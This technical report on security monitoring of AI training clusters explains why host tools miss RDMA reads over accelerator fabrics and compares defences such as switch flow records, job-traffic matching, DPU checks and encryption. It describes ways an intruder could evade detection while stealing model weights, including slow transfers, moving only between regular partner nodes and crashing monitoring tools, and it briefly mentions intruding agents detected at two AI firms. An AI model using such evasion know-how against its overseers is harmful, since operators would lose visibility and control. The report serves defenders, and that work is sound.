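Ordinary security tools usually collect records of an intruder who spreads through the scheduler or shared storage, but they may collect almost none when the intruder reads another node's memory over the fabric. Most of these tools watch the operating system or the edge of the network, and RDMA traffic passes through neither. Some activity on the fabric is very hard to observe by any means. Operators could record much of the rest but usually don't, because recording can slow down training and the results are hard to interpret.

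### What the operating system misses

Security staff usually start with each machine's host network logs and endpoint agents. The logs list connections that pass through the operating system, with the machines involved and often the amount of data. Endpoint agents, programs that watch for malicious activity, record which programs start, which files they open and which other machines they contact. Both get their information from the operating system, so they record little about traffic that uses kernel bypass.

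No program starts and no file opens on the machine whose memory the intruder reads. With GPUDirect RDMA, the adapter reaches accelerator memory without first copying the data through the host's memory, as Avesani and colleagues explain. So even a tool that constantly scanned the host's memory would miss the transfer. The requesting machine holds more evidence, because a program has to run there to make the request. But the intruder controls that machine, and with root access may be able to turn off the agent or alter its records.

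Hintze's 2021 thesis for the US Air Force cites earlier research showing that common traffic analysers can't effectively monitor InfiniBand traffic between hosts. Other forms of kernel bypass have the same problem. AMD's *onload_tcpdump* (2026) explains that Onload, a product that speeds up ordinary network traffic, hides packets from the widely used tools tcpdump, netstat and Wireshark.

Both AMD and NVIDIA offer ways to record the traffic that kernel bypass hides. AMD supplies a separate capture program for Onload. NVIDIA has a feature that lets a standard capture tool record RoCE traffic at the adapter, but it can slow the traffic down, according to *Offloaded Traffic Sniffer*. Full capture would also quickly fill a node's storage. In the example cluster, a node using 30% of its adapters' capacity sends 120 GB per second, or 432 TB per hour. Full capture is therefore better suited to a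 short investigation of one suspicious node than to permanent monitoring.

### Why there is no firewall on the fabric

A firewall inspects packets at a point that all traffic must cross and blocks those that break its rules. This works at the edge of a cluster, where a few connections lead outside. Inside the fabric, two nodes are usually connected by many paths, so the operator would need an inspection device on nearly every link. Each device would have to keep up with 400 Gb/s and add almost no delay.

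Operators are reluctant to accept the delay even at the edge. Servers that transfer data in and out often use a ScienceDMZ, a network area designed for large transfers, instead of a firewall that all the data must pass through, according to a 2024 guide to supercomputers by Guo and colleagues.

The Foundation for American Innovation reached a similar conclusion in a February 2026 gap analysis, which compared widely used security standards with the design of single-owner data centres that train the most advanced AI models. The standards tend to assume that defenders can inspect traffic as it enters or leaves, but a training cluster produces enormous amounts of east-west traffic, which stays between machines inside the data centre. According to the foundation, inspection and enforcement points "simply don't exist in accelerator fabrics".

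This seems right about inspection but too strong about enforcement, at least on the fabric between nodes. InfiniBand switches can enforce partitions, but they let through any traffic from a node in the right partition, including an intruder's requests. The foundation reviewed standards and did not test clusters, so its analysis can't show how much individual operators monitor.

### Too much traffic to copy

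An operator who can't put an inspection device in the path of the traffic can send a copy of the traffic to a separate device. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2025), in *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*, a NIST draft that adapts standard security controls for supercomputers, suggest this for connections with outside systems. The original data then travels without delay. But they also warn that the flows to and from the access zone can already overwhelm standard monitoring tools, and the fabric carries far more:

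- The example cluster has 1,024 nodes with 8 adapters each, or 8,192 adapters. At 50 GB per second each, they can send about 410 TB per second.
- At 30% use, they send about 123 TB per second.
- Over a day of 86,400 seconds, this comes to about 10.6 million TB, or 10.6 exabytes.

Storing one day of this traffic would take about 350,000 30 TB drives. Inspecting a live copy instead would require about 2,460 extra 400 Gb/s links, all running at full capacity. The links would still lose packets at busy moments, because training sends much of its data in short bursts.

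One copy of the 1 TB model is about one part in ten million of the day's traffic, and takes 20 seconds over one adapter at full speed. The copy is easier to find if a defender counts the bytes at each adapter separately. One adapter at 30% use sends about 1,300 TB a day, so the copy would be one part in 1,300 of that adapter's traffic. Over five minutes, the same adapter would normally send 4.5 TB, and a copy made within that time would add 22%. That increase might be noticeable if the job's traffic is steady, but a slower copy would stand out less.

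The operator could also keep only a short description of each packet. At 4 KB per packet, the fabric sends about 30 billion packets per second, so keeping 64 bytes about each would produce 166 PB a day. Sampling one packet in 10,000 would reduce this to about 17 TB a day, which is manageable. The stolen copy would leave about 24,000 entries in the sample.

The theft would therefore be in the records but hard to recognise. Model parameters and gradients are both long runs of numbers, and they legitimately travel between the same nodes. If the model passes through every node during normal training, as in fully sharded data parallelism, even someone who read the packets' full contents might not be able to tell which transfer was the theft.

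### Accelerators and scale-up links

Monitoring tools for accelerators commonly report temperature, load and memory use, which helps operators keep the hardware busy. A security team also wants to know which program read which data, and ordinary tools show little about that. Guo and Tomlinson write that accelerators, with their firmware and drivers, often lack sufficient monitoring.

Scale-up links make this harder because their traffic doesn't pass through the fabric's switches. Even a defender who captured every packet on the fabric would miss it.

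The amount of activity may be easier to observe than its content. A defender could in principle read the same NVLink counters used in *NVBleed*. Directly measuring how much GPU memory was in use could also have exposed the hidden miner in ShadowRay 2.0, which Ray's dashboard missed. But neither measurement would show whether an intruder had read the model.

Prevention matters more where detection is this weak. For example, an accelerator may still hold one user's data when the next user's job begins. Guo and colleagues tell operators to clear the memory between users, which is sensible because the operator might never find out that someone had read the leftover data.

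| Monitoring point | What it usually records | What it misses | Could the operator record what is missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host network logs | Connections through the operating system | RDMA transfers | Yes, at the adapter, but capture may slow the traffic |
| Endpoint agent on the target node | Programs, files and logins | Remote reads of the node's memory | Not through the operating system alone |
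| Firewall | Traffic entering or leaving the cluster | Traffic between nodes on the fabric | In principle, with devices on nearly every link |
| Copied traffic | Whole packets | Most fabric traffic, because of its volume | Partly, by sampling |
| Accelerator and scale-up link tools | Load, temperature, memory in use and some traffic counts | Which program read which data | Apparently not with ordinary tools |

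### Why operators record less than they could

A training job magnifies small delays because all its nodes wait for the slowest one. Suppose, using invented figures, that each update takes one second and an endpoint agent pauses each node for 50 milliseconds once in every 1,000 updates, at random. A single node loses only 0.005% of its time, but with 1,024 nodes, at least one pauses in about 64% of updates, so the whole job loses about 3.2%. If the operator can make the agent run at the same moment on every node, the loss falls back to 0.005%.

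In their draft, Guo and colleagues let operators adapt malware protection where it harms performance, although they consider real-time scanning of running programs the most effective method. They also note that a parallel job can produce the same log entry on many nodes, which quickly fills the available storage. If the central logging service fails, nodes without disks have no permanent place to store their logs.

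Frequent hardware failures make the records hard to interpret. A node that stops responding or sends unusual traffic probably has a fault. Guo and Tomlinson describe silent data corruption, in which a defective chip produces wrong results without reporting an error. They cite research in which attackers altered GPU memory and substantially reduced a model's accuracy. Staff could easily mistake such an attack for a hardware fault.

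Suppose a hypothetical cluster has ten faults a day and one intrusion a year, and a detection tool flags 5% of the faults and 90% of the intrusions. Those rates would be fairly good, but the tool would still raise about 183 false alarms a year, or one every two days, and only about one alarm in 200 would be real. Staff who investigated every alarm for a few months without finding an intruder would probably start to assume that the next one was a fault too.

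Responding to an alarm is also expensive, since isolating one node can halt the entire run. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the cost of lost computing time complicates decisions about containment. If each of the 8,192 accelerators costs $2 an hour (another invented figure) and an interruption lasts two hours, it costs about $33,000. With 200 alarms for each real intrusion, isolating a node every time would cost more than $6.5 million per intrusion caught. That might be a fair price for protecting a very valuable model, but the staff on duty would almost always be halting the run for a false alarm.

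Better fault tolerance would reduce this cost. Guo and Tomlinson describe dynamic replay, in which the surviving nodes recompute only the work that a failed node lost, so the job doesn't have to restart from a checkpoint. If this shortened the interruption to ten minutes, the cost per intrusion caught would fall to about $560,000. Making a job resilient to broken hardware therefore also makes it easier for the security team to remove a suspicious node.

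### What NIST asks for on compute nodes

NIST announced the release of the final version of its security overlay for supercomputers on 4 May 2026 (NIST, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*, 2026). The overlay adapts 60 security controls, the same number as the May 2025 draft (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026).

The draft covers 288 controls. Ten have text written specifically for the computing zone, on subjects such as accounts, automatic logouts, user software, emergency power and clearing accelerator memory, but none of these ten concerns monitoring. The main monitoring control has only a short discussion, which applies to every zone. In it, Guo and colleagues note that internal networks may need special consideration so that collecting information doesn't harm performance, but they don't specify what to collect on a compute node.

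The draft by Guo and colleagues gives the management zone the highest priority for logging, followed by the access zone, storage and, last, the compute nodes. It also allows operators to classify the connections that a user's job makes between its nodes as authorised internal connections. This is reasonable for ordinary jobs, but an intruder working inside a job would be using connections the operator has already approved.

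The draft bases its logging priorities on guidance for a 2021 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets rules for federal agencies. OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026) rescinded that memorandum in May 2026. One of the two objectives OMB now tells agencies to prioritize is monitoring network activity in real time. This is especially difficult on the fabric, so federal operators have a reason to reconsider how little they log there.

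Giving compute nodes the lowest logging priority is still defensible if the operator can't log everything. In the recorded intrusions, attackers moved mostly through credentials and orchestration software, which tend to leave evidence in the management zone. But an operator short of storage or staff may treat logging on compute nodes as optional.

A cluster that holds a valuable model may also need a stricter baseline of security controls. NIST built the overlay on its moderate baseline, but the Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting from the high-impact baseline and documenting where the fabric needs substitute controls. The foundation found that operators currently have to either treat a training cluster like a traditional data centre or improvise their own controls.

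### Is the blind spot overstated?

A defender could reasonably object that an intruder can't do much on the fabric without first leaving evidence elsewhere. Kim and colleagues distinguish the operations that set up RDMA from those that move data. On Linux, a program normally makes the set-up requests through the kernel, which can record them. The exchange of connection details between the two communicating programs also often appears in the host's network logs.

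The number of set-up records would be manageable. In the example cluster, a job that opened eight connections between every pair of nodes would create about 4.2 million records. At 1 KB each, they would take up about 4.2 GB each time the job started, compared with 10.6 exabytes of traffic a day. A connection between two nodes that share no job would be easy to spot in these records.

Starting a job and using a credential also leave ordinary traces. The management zone already holds the job logs, and Guo and colleagues note that staff sometimes add scripts that record which software users run. Cisco reports 130,000 to 160,000 security-related events a day from a test system with ten servers, four of which had GPUs. At the same rate per server, the example cluster would produce roughly 13 to 41 million a day, depending on how many of the ten servers produced Cisco's events. Software can readily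 process that many, though a person could not read them all. Cisco's servers were running finished models, so a training cluster might produce a different number.

The intrusions of July 2026 support this objection. Hugging Face and OpenAI both detected the agents through their own monitoring, without needing to inspect a fabric. But Hugging Face was slow to connect the signals it had, so such signals are only useful if someone can interpret them quickly.

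The objection is strongest against an intruder who is still trying to get into a job. It is much weaker once the intruder controls one of the job's workers, because that worker already has connections and remote keys that the intruder can use without setting up anything new. Forged packets can also travel on existing connections. Set-up records would show that the two nodes were connected, which the operator already knew, but not what passed over the connection.

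## What can defenders observe instead?

Defenders can record which nodes exchange data, how much they exchange and which requests the network rejects, even though they can't inspect most of what crosses the fabric. Because training traffic is so regular, operators can compare these records with the scheduler's list of jobs and look for communication that no job explains. Researchers have shown that operators can collect the necessary data with little overhead. There is much less evidence on how many intrusions this comparison would catch or how often it would raise a false alarm.

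### Which records a compromised node can falsify

An intruder with root on a node can alter anything the node reports about itself, so a signal's value depends largely on who collects it.

| Signal | Who collects it | Can a compromised node falsify it? | Movement it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch counters and flow records | Switches | Not the counts, though it may forge the sender's address | Traffic between nodes that share no job; unusual volumes |
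| Adapter counters | Usually the node's operating system | Yes | Unusual volumes on one adapter |
| Partition violations | Switches, which notify the subnet manager | It can add false ones but can't remove real ones | Attempts to reach another tenant |
| Rejected management requests | The devices that reject them, which notify the subnet manager | It can add false ones but can't remove other devices' reports | Attempts to reconfigure the fabric |
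| Connection set-up | The operating system at each end | Only at its own end | New connections to unfamiliar nodes |
| Job and credential logs | Servers in the management zone | It can't erase them there, but it can act under a stolen name | Movement through the scheduler or with stolen credentials |
| DPU observation | The network card's own processors | Not unless the intruder also compromises the card | Forged packets and forbidden connections |
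| Firmware attestation | A separate server that checks signed measurements | Not without the key in the device's hardware | Altered firmware that would survive a reinstallation |

Flow records are probably the most useful of these for movement over the fabric. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes how switches can copy parts of packets to a separate server, which yields the source, destination, start time, duration and size of each exchange. This avoids most of the overhead of copying whole packets. Adapter counters are less informative. *Harmonic* (Lou, Kong and colleagues, 2024) notes that current adapters report only totals, such as overall bandwidth, and can't attribute them to a particular tenant. But the switch port at the other end of the cable counts the same traffic, so a persistent mismatch between the two counts could mean that the node is misreporting.

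Partition violations are easier to interpret because legitimate jobs should rarely cause them. Oracle's switches notify the subnet manager when they drop a packet with the wrong partition key, and Oracle has set up alerts for these notices. It also investigates unauthorised management access and requests that carry a wrong key. These alerts reveal only failed attempts, so an intruder who uses a job's existing connections won't trigger them.

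When two nodes set up a connection, each keeps its own record, so an intruder would have to compromise both to remove all trace. A cloud provider may not see either record. Lou and colleagues point out that a tenant who rents a whole server controls the software that handles set-up, and that some common virtual machine configurations also bypass the provider's software.

Firmware attestation checks only whether a device is running the expected firmware. When the device starts, a protected component measures the firmware and signs the measurement, which a separate server compares with the expected value. Attestation wouldn't reveal an intruder who used unmodified firmware to read another node's memory.

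### Why training traffic makes a good baseline

Traffic in an ordinary cloud data centre depends on what thousands of customers are doing. *Beyond Traffic Matrix* (2026), a paper on designing networks for AI data centres, describes this traffic as random at a fine scale and the traffic from language-model training as predictable even in detail.

*Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests how predictable traffic between GPUs is. The researchers trained a 39-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs, dividing the work in two ways. In each case, how they divided the model determined which GPUs exchanged data, and the model's architecture determined how much. The researchers could calculate both before the job started. On a larger model, one GPU's traffic alternated between bursts and silence in a pattern that repeated throughout training.

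A trace from a real training run shows similar repetition. In a job on 256 GPUs, flows competed for the same links in 65,870 cases, but these cases fell into only 1,488 distinct patterns (*Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding*, 2026).

Mixture-of-experts models produce less regular traffic, because they route each piece of input to experts selected at run time. Li and colleagues call this traffic semi-predictable. Each expert layer involves four exchanges per batch, and the first determines the other three. A defender could still know which nodes may communicate, but would have to allow for much more variation in volume.

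### Comparing the schedule with the traffic

An operator can compare the scheduler's record of which nodes belong to each job with the switches' record of which nodes exchange data. If two nodes communicate over the fabric but share no job, the operator has a reason to investigate. The comparison doesn't require reading packet contents.

Jiang and colleagues have shown that switch records contain enough information for this. Their system groups GPUs that exchange data, then merges groups that occupy exactly the same servers, because traffic inside a server never reaches the switches. In a test on 2,880 GPUs, the system used one minute of records to identify 19 training jobs, which the researchers confirmed with the teams that ran them. It also distinguished exchanges that combined gradients from those that passed results between layers, and it classified every pair of GPUs correctly in five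 jobs with 1,024 GPUs each.

The system is designed to find slow jobs on a cloud platform where customers don't disclose how they use their servers. It relies on the assumption that only GPUs in the same job communicate, and an intruder could break that assumption. If an intruder in one job read memory in another, the system would probably report the two as a single large job. An operator who also had the scheduler's list would see that they were separate jobs.

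The method depends on the scheduler's records being accurate. An intruder who steals the scheduler's key can start a job in another user's name, and the resulting traffic will match the record. Defenders could detect this movement only in the job and credential logs, for example by noticing that a user who normally works from one login server had submitted a job from a compute node.

### A worked example

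Suppose the example cluster runs 16 training jobs on 64 nodes each, with no partitions between them. The scheduler's list allows 32,256 pairs of nodes to communicate. The other 491,520 pairs, about 94% of the total, should exchange nothing over the fabric. If the switches record 125 GB passing from node 12 in the first job to node 70 in the second, comparing that record with the list flags the transfer at once.

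A finer comparison can help inside a job. Suppose each job trains a 1 TB model on its 512 accelerators. The developers divide the layers into eight stages and train eight copies of the model, so each node holds one stage of one copy. A node then has four regular partners:

- Two hold the neighbouring stages of the same copy. The first and last stages also exchange data in this kind of training, so they count as neighbours.
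- Two hold the same stage in other copies, if the copies combine their gradients in a ring.

Only 128 of the job's 2,016 possible pairs should therefore carry training traffic, or about 6%.

An intruder on a node in the third stage has an eighth of the model, or 125 GB, and needs the other seven stages to complete it. Two of those stages are on nodes that this node regularly communicates with. Reading the remaining five directly would create at least five connections between nodes that don't normally communicate, even though all the nodes are in the same job and partition.

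Defenders need to check the volume of traffic between a node and its two regular partners. Each node sends about 219 GB of gradients per update to the next copy of the model, calculated with the formula that Li and colleagues give for a ring. But Jiang and colleagues found that exchanges between stages are small and consistent in size, so an extra 125 GB on one of those connections could stand out. A slow transfer would be much harder to distinguish from retransmissions and other noise.

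An intruder could also take over one node after another by moving only between nodes that regularly communicate, so no unexpected pair would appear. The defender would then need evidence from the nodes themselves or from the credential logs. If the job uses fully sharded data parallelism, the whole model already passes through every node, so there may be no unusual traffic inside the job.

Storage needs a separate rule because every node legitimately communicates with it. A job normally reads its complete checkpoint only when it starts or recovers from a failure. If the file servers record a 1 TB read and the scheduler shows no job starting or recovering at that time, staff should find out why. This check is simpler than analysing traffic on the fabric, and it covers what may be the easiest way to steal the model.

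The operator also has to maintain the list of expected pairs. Communication libraries may use several rings or other arrangements, and the pattern changes when a spare node replaces a broken one. Deriving the pattern from the job's configuration is safer than learning it by watching the job's first few minutes, provided the intruder can't edit the configuration. If an intruder were already active during those minutes, their traffic would become part of the baseline.

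### What the security studies tested

*Bedrock* (Xing, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) used a programmable switch to monitor RDMA requests as they crossed the network. The switch logged each request's connection, memory address and type of operation, but not the data, and sent the entries to a separate server in batches of eight. It also kept running counts that could reveal some attacks directly. For example, a machine that tried many different remote keys on the same memory would soon exceed a limit.

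The researchers tested nine attack scenarios on RoCE with 25 Gb/s adapters. One was the timing attack from *Pythia*. Once the defence was on, the logging server recognised the attack's pattern and the switch blocked the attacker's requests. In another scenario, the attacker used up more than 20,000 connections within 80 seconds. Limiting each user to 1,000 connections stopped this.

In the scenario closest to silent lateral movement, an attacker controls a node and lets a remote machine read its memory over RDMA. Xing and colleagues had a weaker result for this scenario. They showed that the switch could log these reads, but left it to staff or other software to recognise the theft. They reported no false-alarm rate for any of the attacks.

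Traffic slowed only slightly, with requests taking about 3% longer on average and throughput falling by 1% or less. The switch's capacity may be a tighter limit. Monitoring used 27% of the units that maintain counts inside the switch, and logging used 69%, so running both would leave almost none for anything else. Newer switches have more capacity, but the example cluster's adapters are also 16 times as fast as those in the test.

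Later work on intrusion detection has moved towards programmable network cards. *FSNIC* (2026) presents a detector that analyses flows on such a card using very little of its capacity. Its evaluation used recorded datasets, and tests on a physical card with live traffic are still future work. It is therefore unclear how well the detector would perform on a training fabric, where normal traffic and attacks may both look quite different.

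### Performance tools are not intrusion detectors

Operators already monitor the fabric closely for faults and congestion, and vendors may present this as security monitoring. Some of the same data is useful for both, but performance tools are designed to detect slow jobs, so they may miss a careful intruder who doesn't slow anything down.

In *Harmonic*, Lou and colleagues placed a programmable device between the network adapter and the rest of the server to measure how much of the adapter each tenant was using. They tested it on two directly connected servers with 25 Gb/s adapters. The device kept each tenant within 20% of its guaranteed performance during attacks that existing methods failed to contain, and could react within a millisecond. The time for small reads rose from 3.3 to 5.6 microseconds, mostly because of the prototype's hardware.

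A tenant who read someone else's memory at a modest rate would break none of *Harmonic*'s limits. The device could still be useful for security, because its position in the server lets it match the adapter's memory accesses to the tenant who owns the memory. This might expose remote reads that the operating system misses. But the device gets its map of memory from a driver in the server's kernel, which an intruder with root could alter.

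Jiang and colleagues report that engineers confirmed most of the slowdowns their system flagged. This is useful evidence that the system finds faults, but it can't show how well the same data would reveal an intruder.

### What has anyone measured on DPUs?

A DPU can keep checking a node's traffic even if an intruder has root on the server. *JANUS* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the overhead of these checks on NVIDIA's BlueField-3. Its software checks every RDMA packet against the operator's rules, which can treat operations on the same connection differently, for example by allowing reads but blocking writes.

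In a 200 Gb/s test network, the card kept up with the full rate. 99% of requests took 4.33 microseconds or less, and the checks used less than 4% more of the card's resources. This suggests that inspection at the node can be practical, although the example cluster's adapters run at twice that speed.

*JANUS* enforces rules and doesn't look for unusual behaviour, so it would not stop an intruder who used a permitted connection. Chen and colleagues also assume that the switches and cards are trustworthy. That assumption is reasonable if only the operator can administer the cards, but a defender should check whether root access on the server gives any control over them.

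Akamai (2026) announced a commercial product that would combine its segmentation software with NVIDIA's cards to map communication between workloads, detect anomalies and isolate compromised systems without slowing the accelerators. The company expected a version for BlueField in the second half of 2026 and one for a newer storage design in the first half of 2027. The announcement includes no detection rate, false-alarm rate or measured overhead.

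| Study | Purpose | Test | Result | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues | Security | One switch, 25 Gb/s adapters | Blocked eight kinds of attack and logged a ninth | No rate reported | About 3% more latency |
| Chen and colleagues | Security | BlueField-3 at 200 Gb/s | Checked every packet at full speed | Depends on the operator's rules | Under 4% more of the card's resources |
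| Lou and colleagues | Performance | Two servers at 25 Gb/s | Protected each tenant's share of the adapter | Not an intrusion detector | About 2 microseconds per request |
| Jiang and colleagues | Performance | 2,880 GPUs on a working platform | Identified 19 jobs | Engineers confirmed most slowdown alerts, but no rate reported | Near zero, according to the developers |

A buyer should ask the same questions about NVIDIA's DOCA Argus, a threat-detection product for BlueField cards. Speed tests don't show whether a card can recognise an intruder, so the buyer needs to know which attacks an independent team tried, whether a real training job was running at the time, and how many false alarms the product raised.

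### A thousand false alarms a day

The false-alarm rate matters so much because a large cluster produces a huge number of measurements. Suppose a detector gives one verdict per minute on each of the 8,192 adapters in the example cluster:

- There are 1,440 minutes in a day, so the detector gives about 11.8 million verdicts.
- If it wrongly flags one in 10,000, it raises about 1,180 false alarms a day.
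- If each takes ten minutes to check (an invented figure), the work takes 197 hours, or about 25 people on eight-hour shifts.

To keep false alarms to one a day, the detector could be wrong only once in 11.8 million verdicts. None of the studies in the table reports a rate close to this.

A common statistical rule, which flags values more than three standard deviations above the average, would do much worse. If the measurements followed a normal distribution, about 0.135% of ordinary values would exceed that limit, causing roughly 16,000 false alarms a day with one verdict per adapter per minute. Jiang and colleagues use this rule, but they apply it to training steps and groups of GPUs, so their system makes far fewer comparisons. False alarms also do less harm there, because an engineer can investigate a suspected slowdown without halting the job.

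Defenders could reduce false alarms by requiring two flagged minutes in a row. This would cut them to about one every eight or nine days if errors were independent, but they aren't, because a damaged cable may produce strange readings for hours. Waiting for a second warning also gives an attacker more time. One adapter could transfer the example model in 20 seconds, so the transfer might be over before even the first warning.

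Combining different kinds of evidence seems more promising. Suppose 1% of nodes have an unusual login or credential request in a given hour, and these are unrelated to errors on the fabric. If staff investigated only nodes with both signals, the 1,180 alarms would fall to about 12. Staff would miss an intruder who left no trace in the credential logs, so they might keep the other alarms to investigate later.

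Rules with a definite answer also help. Two nodes either share a job or don't, so most false alarms from comparing their jobs would come from outdated records or configuration errors, which the operator can fix. Operators should probably start with job comparisons, partition violations and storage reads, and treat unusual volumes as supporting evidence.

### When the monitoring tool is the weak point

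Operators often install monitoring software on every node, and this software has its own flaws. NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter reads GPU data such as memory use, load, power consumption and errors. Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline* reports that the security company Lava found more than 2,000 GPU servers with the tool open to the internet and no login. The servers belonged to about 300 organisations and were worth around $100 million. Anyone who found them could see what equipment an organisation had and how heavily the equipment was being used.

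Lava also found a flaw that let an attacker crash the tool without logging in. Hundreds of the exposed servers were at risk. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 8.2 out of 10 and lists denial of service and information disclosure as possible results. NVIDIA issued the official record on 28 July 2026 and has released a fix. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026) listed no known exploitation at that time. Lava has a commercial interest in publicising such findings, but NVIDIA confirmed the flaw.

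The count covers only servers reachable from the internet. Many more may accept requests from anywhere inside the cluster. An intruder who has compromised one machine there could use the tool to find busy nodes, or crash it to hide activity.

AMD acknowledged that a flaw in its equivalent tool could let a remote attacker change GPU settings without logging in, though only if the operator had installed the tool from its Debian package. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0481* (2026) lists the severity as 9.2. AMD argues that firewalls and segmentation greatly reduce the practical risk in modern data centres. A firewall at the edge of the cluster would not help against an intruder already on another node, though segmentation would.

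Management channels carry a similar risk. Mitchell (2026), in *Researchers find 36,872 exposed server management interfaces*, reports that nearly 25,000 of the BMCs Lava found on the internet disclosed material derived from passwords before login.

These cases support restricting monitoring tools rather than removing them. A tool that only needs to read measurements should have no permission to change settings, and should respond only to the server that collects its data. That server also needs strong protection, because it can reach every node. If a tool stops reporting, the operator should treat this as a possible security event and check the node through a separate channel, such as the switch's own counters.

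## Would authenticating and encrypting every connection remove the need for trust?

Authenticating and encrypting every connection would reduce the need for trust but not remove it. Together, these measures can stop outsiders from reading or forging a job's traffic, which ordinary RDMA does little to prevent. They do much less against an intruder who controls one of the job's own nodes, because that node has valid keys and its requests come from the machine they name. How far such an intruder can get depends mainly on how many machines share each key and what the key permits.

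### What NIST recommends

In their July 2026 draft, Guo and Tomlinson recommend combining zero trust with hardware roots of trust and confidential computing, which runs a program in a protected environment that the machine's operator and operating system can't read.

The draft gives no guidance on applying any of this to the fabric. It mentions InfiniBand, NVLink and RDMA only when describing how AI data centres work, and doesn't cover whether adapters should encrypt RDMA traffic or which machines should share a key. An operator could follow the advice for every login and leave the fabric unchanged. Comments closed on 25 September, and a later version may be more specific.

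Guo and Tomlinson also claim that zero trust prevents an attacker from stealing the model even if one component is compromised. This may be true of a component that never needs the model, such as a monitoring server with narrow permissions. It isn't true of a node in fully sharded training, because the whole model passes through it as part of its authorised work.

### What each protection stops

With authentication, the sender adds to each packet a short code computed with a secret key, and the receiver drops any packet whose code is wrong. An attacker without the key can still put a false address on a packet but can't compute the right code. This would stop most of the injection attacks that researchers have demonstrated on RDMA. It would also make a stolen remote key useless to a machine that lacked the connection's secret key.

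Encryption hides data from someone who controls a switch or taps a cable. If it covers the packet headers, it hides remote keys and memory addresses too. But encryption alone doesn't prove who sent the data or that nobody changed it on the way, so most modern designs combine it with authentication.

Attestation provides evidence about the software on a machine. NVIDIA, for example, burns a unique identity key into each GPU during manufacture. The GPU can sign a report on its own state with a key that traces back to this identity key, and another machine can check the report before sharing any secrets.

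A key that authenticates only a machine doesn't show which user on that machine sent a packet. For this reason, IPsec failed to stop attacks by an ordinary user on the victim's own node in the *NeVerMore* tests.

### Encryption at the speed of the fabric

Ordinary processors are too slow to encrypt this much traffic. Heer and colleagues used all 16 cores of a server processor and reached about 3.6 GB per second with very large transfers. A node in the example cluster can send 400 GB per second through its eight adapters, about 111 times as much. A newer processor would do better, but probably not by enough. Designers have therefore moved the work into network hardware.

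Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2020) presented an early design, *sRDMA*, that uses programmable adapters. It authenticates packets, can encrypt the data and adds its own memory protection. They list eavesdropping, spoofing and the replay of recorded packets among the attacks it prevents. It was meant mainly to stop attackers in the network, such as someone who controls a switch.

Heer and colleagues' adapter, BALBOA, encrypts at its full speed of 100 Gb/s. The two ends of a connection can exchange keys when they set it up. The researchers report that encryption takes ten clock cycles, or 25 nanoseconds, although ten cycles at their stated clock speed would take 40. A ring AllReduce across 1,024 nodes has 2,046 steps, so even adding 40 nanoseconds at each end of every step would delay an update by only about 0.16 milliseconds.

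However, BALBOA's encryption is too weak to copy. It uses AES, the standard cipher, in ECB mode, which encrypts each block of data separately. Identical blocks therefore look identical after encryption, and the receiver can't tell whether someone has altered or rearranged them. AES-GCM is a better choice because it also authenticates the data, and hardware can still process many blocks at once. Its main danger is that if the sender ever uses the same starting value twice with one key, an attacker might be able to work out secrets that protect the traffic.

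*1RMA* (Singhvi, Akella and colleagues, 2020) describes an adapter that Google used in production, which encrypted at 100 Gb/s and could change keys with little disruption. It replaced standard RDMA with a different protocol, so an operator can't get the same result just by changing a setting on an InfiniBand or RoCE adapter.

The adapters in the example cluster run four times as fast. Many modern adapters include encryption hardware, and some run at up to 800 Gb/s, but the encryption hardware may be slower than the network port. Heer and colleagues say, based on their own early tests and earlier research, that the hardware on NVIDIA's BlueField cards can't encrypt data fast enough to fill the link. A buyer should therefore ask for a speed measurement with encryption turned on. If encryption halved the usable bandwidth, each large exchange of gradients would take about twice as long, a far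 greater slowdown than a few nanoseconds of delay.

Switches can also do the encryption. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* tests AES-128 in programmable switches and finds that they can protect RDMA traffic at high speed without using the nodes' processors. The data presumably still crosses the cable between the node and its first switch unencrypted, and an intruder who controls that switch can read it. MACsec encrypts each Ethernet link separately, so an intruder who controls any switch along the way can read the data. Encryption between the two adapters keeps the data unreadable to the switches.

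Ultra Ethernet, an industry standard for AI and supercomputer networks, includes encryption and authentication in its transport protocol. Its designers wanted thousands of nodes in a job to share keys efficiently. Sharing keys makes encryption easier to run at scale but also increases what an intruder may gain from one node.

| Design | Where encryption happens | What it protects | Speed or cost |
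|---|---|---|---|
| sRDMA | Programmable adapter | Packets and access to memory | Apparently up to 25 Gb/s |
| BALBOA | Programmable adapter | Secrecy of the data, but not its integrity | Full speed at 100 Gb/s |
| 1RMA | Google's own adapter | Traffic between machines | Full speed at 100 Gb/s |
| Encryption in switches | Programmable switch | Traffic after the first switch | High throughput without using the nodes' processors |
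| NVIDIA's confidential computing | Processor and GPU | A virtual machine and its GPU, but not the fabric | About 10–20% more latency |

The 25 Gb/s figure for sRDMA comes from Heer and colleagues, who give it as the limit of recent work on secure RDMA protocols and appear to mean sRDMA.

### Confidential computing stops short of the fabric

Confidential computing protects a job from an attacker who controls the host beneath it. The processor encrypts the memory of a confidential virtual machine, so the host's administrators and operating system can't read it. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) examined how NVIDIA extends this protection to the H100 GPU. The virtual machine and the GPU encrypt most of what passes between them, but the researchers found some control information that was neither encrypted nor signed, and they reported their findings to NVIDIA.

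This could prevent an intruder who took over a host through its BMC from reading the job's memory. It would not stop a poisoned library from reading the job's data, because the library runs inside the virtual machine, where that data is available. Gu and colleagues note that a compromise of the virtual machine effectively undermines the GPU's protection too.

RDMA also conflicts with the way confidential virtual machines handle network adapters. They normally treat an adapter as untrusted and don't let it access private memory, so software has to encrypt the data and then copy it to a shared buffer. This loses much of the benefit of RDMA and puts the slow processor back in the data path.

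A newer approach, trusted I/O, lets the virtual machine verify a device and then give it direct access. In February 2026, Linux gained initial support for one part of this, encryption of the PCIe link between a processor and its devices. If operators extend trusted I/O to network adapters, the job will also have to trust the adapters' firmware.

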